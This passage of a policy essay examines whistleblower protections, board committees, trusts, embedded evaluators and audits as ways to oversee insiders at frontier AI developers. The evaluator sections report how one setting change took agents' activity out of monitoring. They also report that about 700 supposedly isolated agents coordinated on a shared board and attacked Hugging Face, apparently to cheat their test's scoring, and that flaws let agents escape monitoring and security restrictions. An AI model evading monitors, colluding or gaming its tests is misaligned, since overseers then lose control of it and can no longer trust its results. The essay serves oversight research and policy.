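The main practical objection to the reasoning in *Shayler* is that few people are known to have used these channels. Little is public about how many people consulted the staff counsellor or what happened to their complaints. Even if few did, the reason could be that the services behaved well, that staff solved problems with their managers, or that nobody trusted the counsellor, so low use alone doesn't show whether the system works.

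Katharine Gun's experience gives some support to the third explanation. In 2003 Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations before the invasion of Iraq. She later said she hadn't gone to the staff counsellor because she didn't think it would have any practical effect. Prosecutors dropped the case against her in 2004.

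Thomas Drake's experience was more discouraging because he did use an official channel. As a senior official at the US National Security Agency, he helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate an expensive surveillance project. He later talked to a reporter, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. The next year, prosecutors dropped all ten charges and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence.

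Prosecutors said they were pursuing Drake over his handling of secret documents, not his help to the inspector general. Even if that is true, a colleague who had watched this would have had good reason to avoid both the reporter and the inspector general.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

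The letter asked companies to give up the non-disparagement terms described earlier and to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

The most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but did not say who would decide whether it was adequate. A company could reply, as the majority did in *Snepp*, that one employee cannot safely judge what the public may know. That reply is much weaker if the company offers nobody independent to make the judgement instead.

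OpenAI said at the time that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two OpenAI employees had used the internal route months before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

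*The New York Times* saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. There is less evidence about whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Any large company receives many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that preceded a disaster. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening its research and testing. However, the two employees had already raised their concerns with the company's top executives, and they had no one to turn to who could review the executives' answer and overrule it.

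Five weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that the complaints began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. According to the full text carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

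In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a warning memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board. He said it later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was a leak. He had sent a planning document to outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, led to his departure. An independent body with access to the memo, the document and his personnel file could have tested both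 accounts.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that its main code repository does not contain model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, with strict access controls. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, described OpenAI's recent actions as the security programme "doing its job".

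OpenAI had made some changes before the article appeared. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. This was after the attack on Hugging Face, so it may have been prompted more by the attack than by years of warnings from staff.

Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. He told *The New York Times* that his report stalled in the official programme until he contacted OpenAI's security chief and friends who worked there, all of whom responded. A channel that works well only for people with contacts inside the company will miss many problems, especially those that contractors find.

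### Protections in force

An insider who wants to report a danger outside the company needs a law that covers who is reporting, what they report and who receives the report. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's general whistleblower law, the European Union's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

| Law | Who has protection | Former staff and contractors | What they may report | To whom |
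|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors left out; former staff not mentioned | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Private-sector employees | Former staff and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
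| European Union | People who learn of a breach through their work | Both | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Employees | Both | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security weakness | A superior, someone at the company who can investigate, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

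SB 53's protections took effect in January 2026. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. The Act also protects a covered employee who reports that a developer has broken the Act, for example by making a false statement about its risks. The employee can therefore report some kinds of concealment without having to allege a catastrophic risk.

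The limit on who is protected seems more serious. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened its safeguards. An engineer who notices a danger while repairing a server has no protection under the Act if her job does not include handling risk. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

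SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the employee who reported every month on what it is doing about the report, and it must inform directors of reports at least every three months. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives were responsible for safety risks and their warning met the Act's tests, it could have reached the board through this channel.

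### How the EU rules work

From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers current and former staff, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. People can also go straight to a public authority.

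The person may go public if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. They may also go public immediately if they have good reason to think that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authority would probably ignore the report or expose them to retaliation. None of the American laws in the table protects a disclosure to the press.

The directive covers breaches of law, including the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. An employee in Dublin who thinks her company is guarding its model weights poorly can therefore report a possible breach. A colleague in San Francisco can send the same information to the EU's AI Office, but if she were fired for it, she would have trouble using European law to get her job back.

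The directive also leaves national rules on classified information unchanged, so it would be risky to rely on it when disclosing the results of a government's secret tests. Staff in London have to rely on Britain's own whistleblower law. It covers disclosures about dangers to health and safety, but does not protect someone who commits a crime, such as an official secrets offence, by making the disclosure.

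### The American bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths.

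It would also protect reports of a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The warnings Reuters described fit this wording well. The emails about poorly monitored tests fit it less well, and their senders would probably have had to argue that the tests posed a substantial and specific danger.

Someone who suffers retaliation would complain first to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary does not issue a final decision within 180 days, they could usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Someone who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. A company could not use a contract to take away these rights or require arbitration first.

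Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can prove a dismissal was retaliation when the company gives another reason, which is why these remedies matter. They describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation.

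The bill protects only a "lawful act", which may leave a gap. The trade-secret immunity described earlier covers confidential reports of suspected violations of law. An employee who tells a senator about a danger that involves no lawbreaking could have a good claim if she is fired, but still be sued over the trade secrets in her report. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to everything the bill allows people to report.

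The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in November 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that 22 groups have endorsed it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and the Democrat Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to negotiate that bill in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

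A separate House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, has its own whistleblower protections. But it would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections for employees survived.

### A reporting route for AI developers

Without waiting for Congress, a developer can state in every confidentiality agreement that reporting a suspected danger or wrongdoing to the oversight body is an authorised disclosure, whatever secrets the report contains. The clause should cover contractors, outside evaluators and former staff.

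| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report and acknowledge it | Oversight body's staff | 2 days |
| Decide whether it needs an inquiry | Members with no connection to the case | 14 days |
| Answer in writing, with reasons | Management | 7 days |
| Accept the answer, investigate further or order a temporary halt | Oversight body | 14 days |
| Tell the person what happened, as far as secrecy allows | Oversight body's staff | 3 days after each decision |

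The time limits are suggestions, partly borrowed from the American intelligence route. A report of immediate danger would need an answer within hours. Unlike Maguire, management would never hold the only copy of a complaint or decide whether it qualified. If OpenAI's executives had needed to explain in writing to an outside group why the release date was more important than monitoring the tests, they might have given a better reason or changed their minds.

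Anonymity is hard to guarantee when few people know the secret. If only ten people know which test questions drew a dangerous answer from a model, a complaint about those questions must have come from one of them. The oversight body could hide that it received a complaint by including that test in its next routine comparison of test summaries with full results. Managers might still guess who complained, so the body should also review any dismissal, demotion or loss of access that affects one of the ten during the following year.

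Employees who report in good faith should be protected even if they are mistaken, because an employee in one compartment often can't see the evidence that would show that her fear is unfounded. This protection shouldn't cover deliberately false accusations. The person accused should be able to respond to the evidence before the oversight body makes a finding, under the same rules as in an access case.

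As worded, the American laws may also fail to protect reports to an independent oversight body. SB 53 protects internal reports to a superior or to another covered employee who can investigate, and a member of an independent body may be neither. The federal bill refers to an individual "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, which might cover a paid outside member, though this is open to dispute. Until legislators name such bodies in the law, a developer could run its SB 53 reporting channel through the oversight body's staff and promise in the contract to treat every report to the body as protected.

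The oversight body should publish how many reports it receives each year, how many it upholds and how long it takes to resolve them. It should also survey staff anonymously about whether they know how to report wrongdoing to it and would do so. If it receives no reports and most staff say they would be afraid to make one, it can't take the lack of reports as evidence that there is no wrongdoing.

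## The oversight bodies AI developers have now

A reporting route like this one needs a body to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a group partly outside management, and in 2026 both companies let outside researchers work in their offices. Nobody designed these arrangements to supervise insiders, but one might be adapted to do so. How well it would work depends on who appoints the members, what they see, what they can stop, what they may publish, and whether they have any authority over individual insiders.

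### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up this committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. After a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, OpenAI removed Altman and made it an independent board committee. The Decoder reports that its chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of the website Quora, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

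Senior managers brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It also agreed that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk rules allowed the release.

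That is more power than the British or Norwegian intelligence committees have, since neither can give orders. But the company's managers decide much of what its committee hears. They may brief it on a new model without mentioning how many contractors can use the model without safeguards, and executives may not pass on warnings that staff email to them. The committee's announced powers also cover only models and the processes around them, so it can't refuse someone access to the weights or hear an appeal from a researcher the company has dismissed.

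### Anthropic's trust and its reporting route

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors, so the chief executive can't simply replace a critic. The trustees hold special shares that let them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and under the original plan the number they elect grows to a majority of the board.

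The power to choose directors is strong but slow to take effect. Trustees who thought a release was reckless could appoint directors who would replace the chief executive, but they couldn't order anyone to switch the model off immediately. The company must give them notice of certain major decisions, but the trust has no inspectors to check what the company tells it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

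Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its safety policy deals more directly with individuals. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The company promised to investigate reports, protect the people who made them, and keep the board informed of serious cases. Complaints about the officer would go to one or more directors.

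This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a bigger one, because a complaint about the chief executive would go first to someone who works for him. Anthropic could send such complaints straight to the trustees, who don't depend on him for a salary and don't own shares that might lose value. The trustees would need staff to investigate and a rule against the company withholding relevant files.

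### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which are models that do long tasks on its computers. The fullest account of this kind of review is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI.

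The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so it was no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for letting evaluators inside. An engineer who knew about the setting could presumably have used it to hide an agent's work. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of hearing about it.

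METR's review was small and covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's public report describes no procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

Despite working inside Anthropic, METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that one section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it access to models and let it use them for free.

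### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, instead of the planned two. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was on contract to METR, as the three disclose.

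OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat.

The team could not run the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent another attack. The report therefore explains in detail how the agents involved in the attack behaved, but it does not examine which managers knew that the monitoring was weak. METR acknowledges that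 a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the agreed description of its scope and terms, but the two sides negotiated wording to describe most of the gaps. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. Redacted British intelligence reports don't usually tell readers this much about what was removed.

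METR and Redwood worked under much more restrictive terms in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, and the review ran from 21 July to 11 August. They found one way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and another to escape security restrictions and act with all their user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

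### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting outside evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

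Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and it agreed to fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The choice was awkward because a consultancy that hopes to sell more services with Anthropic has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

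The arrangement with METR looks much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

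On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which will check OpenAI's tests of model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines how models work internally. The agreements cover narrower subjects and mostly short periods.

| Review | Evaluators and time | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
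| Anthropic's monitoring, March | 1 from METR, three weeks | A report with some redactions |
| Hugging Face attack, July and August | 2 from METR and 1 from Redwood, six days | A detailed report; OpenAI could redact nearly anything non-public |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | 1 each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
| Anthropic's risks and practices, from October | 6 from METR; Amodei had promised ongoing access | Their own assessments, with narrow redactions |
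| Covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, from November | 6 from Apollo, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI's alignment tests, from November | Transluce, six weeks | Findings, but none about models that only OpenAI uses |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the OpenAI agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

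Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything based on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a hidden test result can't count on Apollo making it public, even if the report is true.

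### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since said that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with the company for slightly better access and asking colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised it.

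Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to say whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, or the company may have punished them for being too helpful to its critics. Either way, other staff will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

An oversight body for insiders should settle disputes like this one, because the evidence is confidential, the company is a party to the case, and the alleged offence is sharing information with people whose job is to check on the company. No body described here has a stated power to hear the researchers' side and reverse the decision. Anthropic's instruction to speak freely to METR reduces the problem by authorising the conversation. An employee would still need to know what happens if a manager later decides that she said too much.

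### The terms GovAI's authors recommend

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on terms before an assessment starts.

They recommend that evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company should grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluators. They would also like the assessments to run continuously, because a company's systems change too quickly for occasional visits to provide much assurance.

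The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and control its text. The company could redact a narrow range of sensitive information, but not a finding that is merely embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company would then publish its response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

The paper proposes escalating a problem in steps if it is serious or the company leaves it unresolved. A named senior employee is accountable for the company's response, and the next step up is the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Charnock and colleagues want government bodies to be added as a further step as the system matures, but accept that developers may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

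The second step is weaker than it sounds because, as the paper points out, escalation works only if the oversight body is independent and can compel action. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors. Neither group has announced a procedure for suspending executives' access during an investigation if an evaluator reports that they are bypassing the access rules.

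Charnock and colleagues also discuss cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator couldn't join the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. These periods are meant to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival or going easy on a future employer. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under strong restrictions might in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who can often move directly to a competitor.

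That comparison depends on whether the restriction is enforceable. Congress imposed the wait on bank examiners by statute, but a private contract imposing it on an AI evaluator would probably be unenforceable in California. Employers there could use paid notice instead, but few nonprofits could afford it for many people. Under the paper's final list of minimum terms, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties, but the list doesn't include cooling-off periods.

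### Who supervises the evaluators?

An embedded evaluator has an insider's access but works for an outside organization. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They also warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR has now worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may know weaknesses of two direct competitors.

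An evaluator working on site can also learn things by accident. They may overhear a conversation about another project, which is a leak the company would want to prevent. An employee may also tell them about a worry that management has never heard, and this may be the most useful information they get that month.

Contracts provide some oversight. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside biology experts who tried their own scenarios on a model without safeguards. Outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI approves what they publish. In one contract excerpt it released, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

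Two years of confidentiality is reasonable for most business information but too short for some dangerous test results, which may not count as trade secrets. A developer that uses this clause should list those results separately, as in its contracts with staff.

Day to day, the developer does most of the supervising. At OpenAI, staff accompanied METR's and Redwood's researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. These precautions against theft are sensible, but they put the evaluators in much the same position as the Senate investigators who used the CIA's computers, because the company could read their notes or cut off their access after an unwelcome discovery. Logs of the evaluators' work should go to a security officer outside the team being assessed, with a copy for the oversight body.

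METR once had a Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee. It appointed the committee when it was called ARC Evals, because its experiments could cause harm if nobody supervised them properly. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that publishing the full details of ARC Evals' methods could also have made dangerous capabilities easier to develop. The committee could advise ARC Evals on its most dangerous work and publicly criticise the organisation, but had no power to bind it.

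Public criticism would hurt ARC Evals, whose influence depends on its reputation. But ARC Evals chose the committee's members, and the remit gave them no stated right to inspect records or discipline a researcher. It is unclear whether the committee still exists. According to METR, ARC Evals became METR in December 2023, but two years later the committee's page still used the old name and listed no members.

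*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The new body would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

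This would help to keep out incompetent or compromised organisations, but it would be too remote to notice a single evaluator misusing a model. The developer's own oversight body could do that by holding evaluators to the same rules as staff, with the same access tiers, logs and right to a hearing. The right to a hearing matters most when the accused evaluator has just criticised the company.

### Illinois and the White House accord

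Every outside review described here has depended on the developer's consent. But from 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of the most capable models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that the audit covers compliance with the part of the law that requires each developer to publish a safety framework.

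How much an audit helps with insiders will probably depend on what developers write in their frameworks. If a framework promises that two people must approve every copy of the weights, an auditor can ask for the approval records, but a general promise to protect the weights gives the auditor much less to test. The developer also hires the auditor, and may prefer one who asks easy questions. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing that risk with standard terms that stop developers from shopping around.

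The White House accord came sooner but is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. In principle, this combination could supervise insiders quite well, because an auditor could examine the access logs and report to directors, who could then act against an executive.

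OpenAI's first steps suggest a narrower reading of the accord. Thezvi reports that OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and those agreements cover how models behave and whether the company's tests would catch problems. A company could therefore claim to honour the accord without any outsider checking who can copy the weights. Even a strict auditor would normally report on whether the controls work, and would have no authority to decide whether a particular engineer should lose access.

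### What is missing for personnel

Embedded evaluators could eventually examine more of this. Charnock and colleagues' minimum programme covers only the monitoring, restriction and alignment of AI systems, but they list the protection of model weights as a possible later subject. The table lists what an oversight body for insiders would have to do, alongside the closest existing equivalent.

| Task | Closest existing arrangement | What none of these bodies has announced it will do |
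|---|---|---|
| See secret records | METR's access at Anthropic; management briefings for OpenAI's committee | Regularly check who has access, including contractors and executives |
| Decide on access | OpenAI's committee can halt a model's release | Refuse an executive access to weights or a safeguard-free model |
| Supervise use | Evaluators test how well developers monitor AI agents | Test whether a developer would notice misuse by a person |
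| Hear complaints | Anthropic's anonymous route for breaches of its policy | Investigate a complaint about the chief executive without relying on his staff |
| Judge individual cases | The developer's own managers | Hear an appeal from an employee or evaluator accused of a leak |
| Deal with former staff | Confidentiality agreements | Tell them when a secret has expired, or review a risky new job |
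| Report outside the company | Embedded evaluators' reports; Illinois audits from 2028 | Publish how many insiders lost access, and how many appealed successfully |

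## Who the body should answer to, tested on three cases

An oversight body that took on these missing tasks would need someone to appoint its members, pay its staff and receive its findings. It could be a committee of the company's board, part of an industry association, an office in a government agency, or a separate body that a legislature creates by statute and that reports to the legislature.

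### Four possible homes

| Home | Access | Speed | Legal force | Independence | Danger of political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Anything the company holds, if directors know to ask | Hours | Can give managers orders and dismiss them | Weak; directors answer to investors and rely on the chief executive for information | Low |
| Industry association | Whatever its members agree to show | Days or weeks | Contract only, and a member can leave | Free of any single company, but all of them pay for it | Low |
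| Government agency | Broad, if a law grants it | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Orders, fines and prosecution | Free of the company, but not of the government | High |
| Statutory body reporting to a legislature | Broad, if the statute grants it | Days for an inspection, much longer for anything that needs a vote | Can compel evidence, but may be unable to give orders | Strong, if members have fixed terms and a secure budget | Moderate; parties may fight over seats |

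A board's power to dismiss a chief executive can fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had explained very little, so staff could not judge whether they were right.

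An industry association can put pressure on executives if a regulator backs it. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because its operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's directors that the company's management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter would probably have mattered much less if the plant had still been running. AI developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but no regulator that could close a developer as the commission closed Peach Bottom.

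Government agencies can move quickly. President Trump gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the leading developers had agreed to it by early August. The director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models the scheme covered. During a review of up to 30 days, the government would reportedly log all access to the model in detail and limit access by the developer's own employees.

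That last rule amounts to government supervision of insiders, but an engineer who lost access under it could not look it up, because the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

An agency's members may also be easier to remove than the law suggests. By statute, a president can dismiss a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said there had been no cause.

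A body that answers to a legislature has better protection. The Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for the US Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give the power to carry out laws to an officer it can remove. An American oversight body on this model could inspect records and report on them, but it probably couldn't order a company to suspend anyone. The company could give it that power by contract if every insider, including the chief executive, agreed in advance to accept the body's decisions about access.

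### The case for private oversight

Brundage and colleagues make the most developed case for leaving inspection to independent private organisations. They argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, staff and agility. They add that companies already share secrets, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. A developer could sign a contract with a private body within weeks, whereas the federal whistleblower bill has been waiting in Congress since May 2025.

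Other writers worry more about what a government would do with the power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take tighter control of advanced AI. He warns that blind trust in this process could put intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" in control of the technology. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour some government preparation but want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the unpublished federal framework was a "de facto licensing regime".

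The June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer gives these warnings some support. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a middle option. The power to suspend one person's access would be much narrower than the power to switch off a model.

But private oversight has a serious limit, which Brundage and colleagues themselves describe. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach the first level, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Private auditors can therefore help an honest company find its mistakes, but they can't yet be relied on to catch a dishonest chief executive.

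### The case for public oversight

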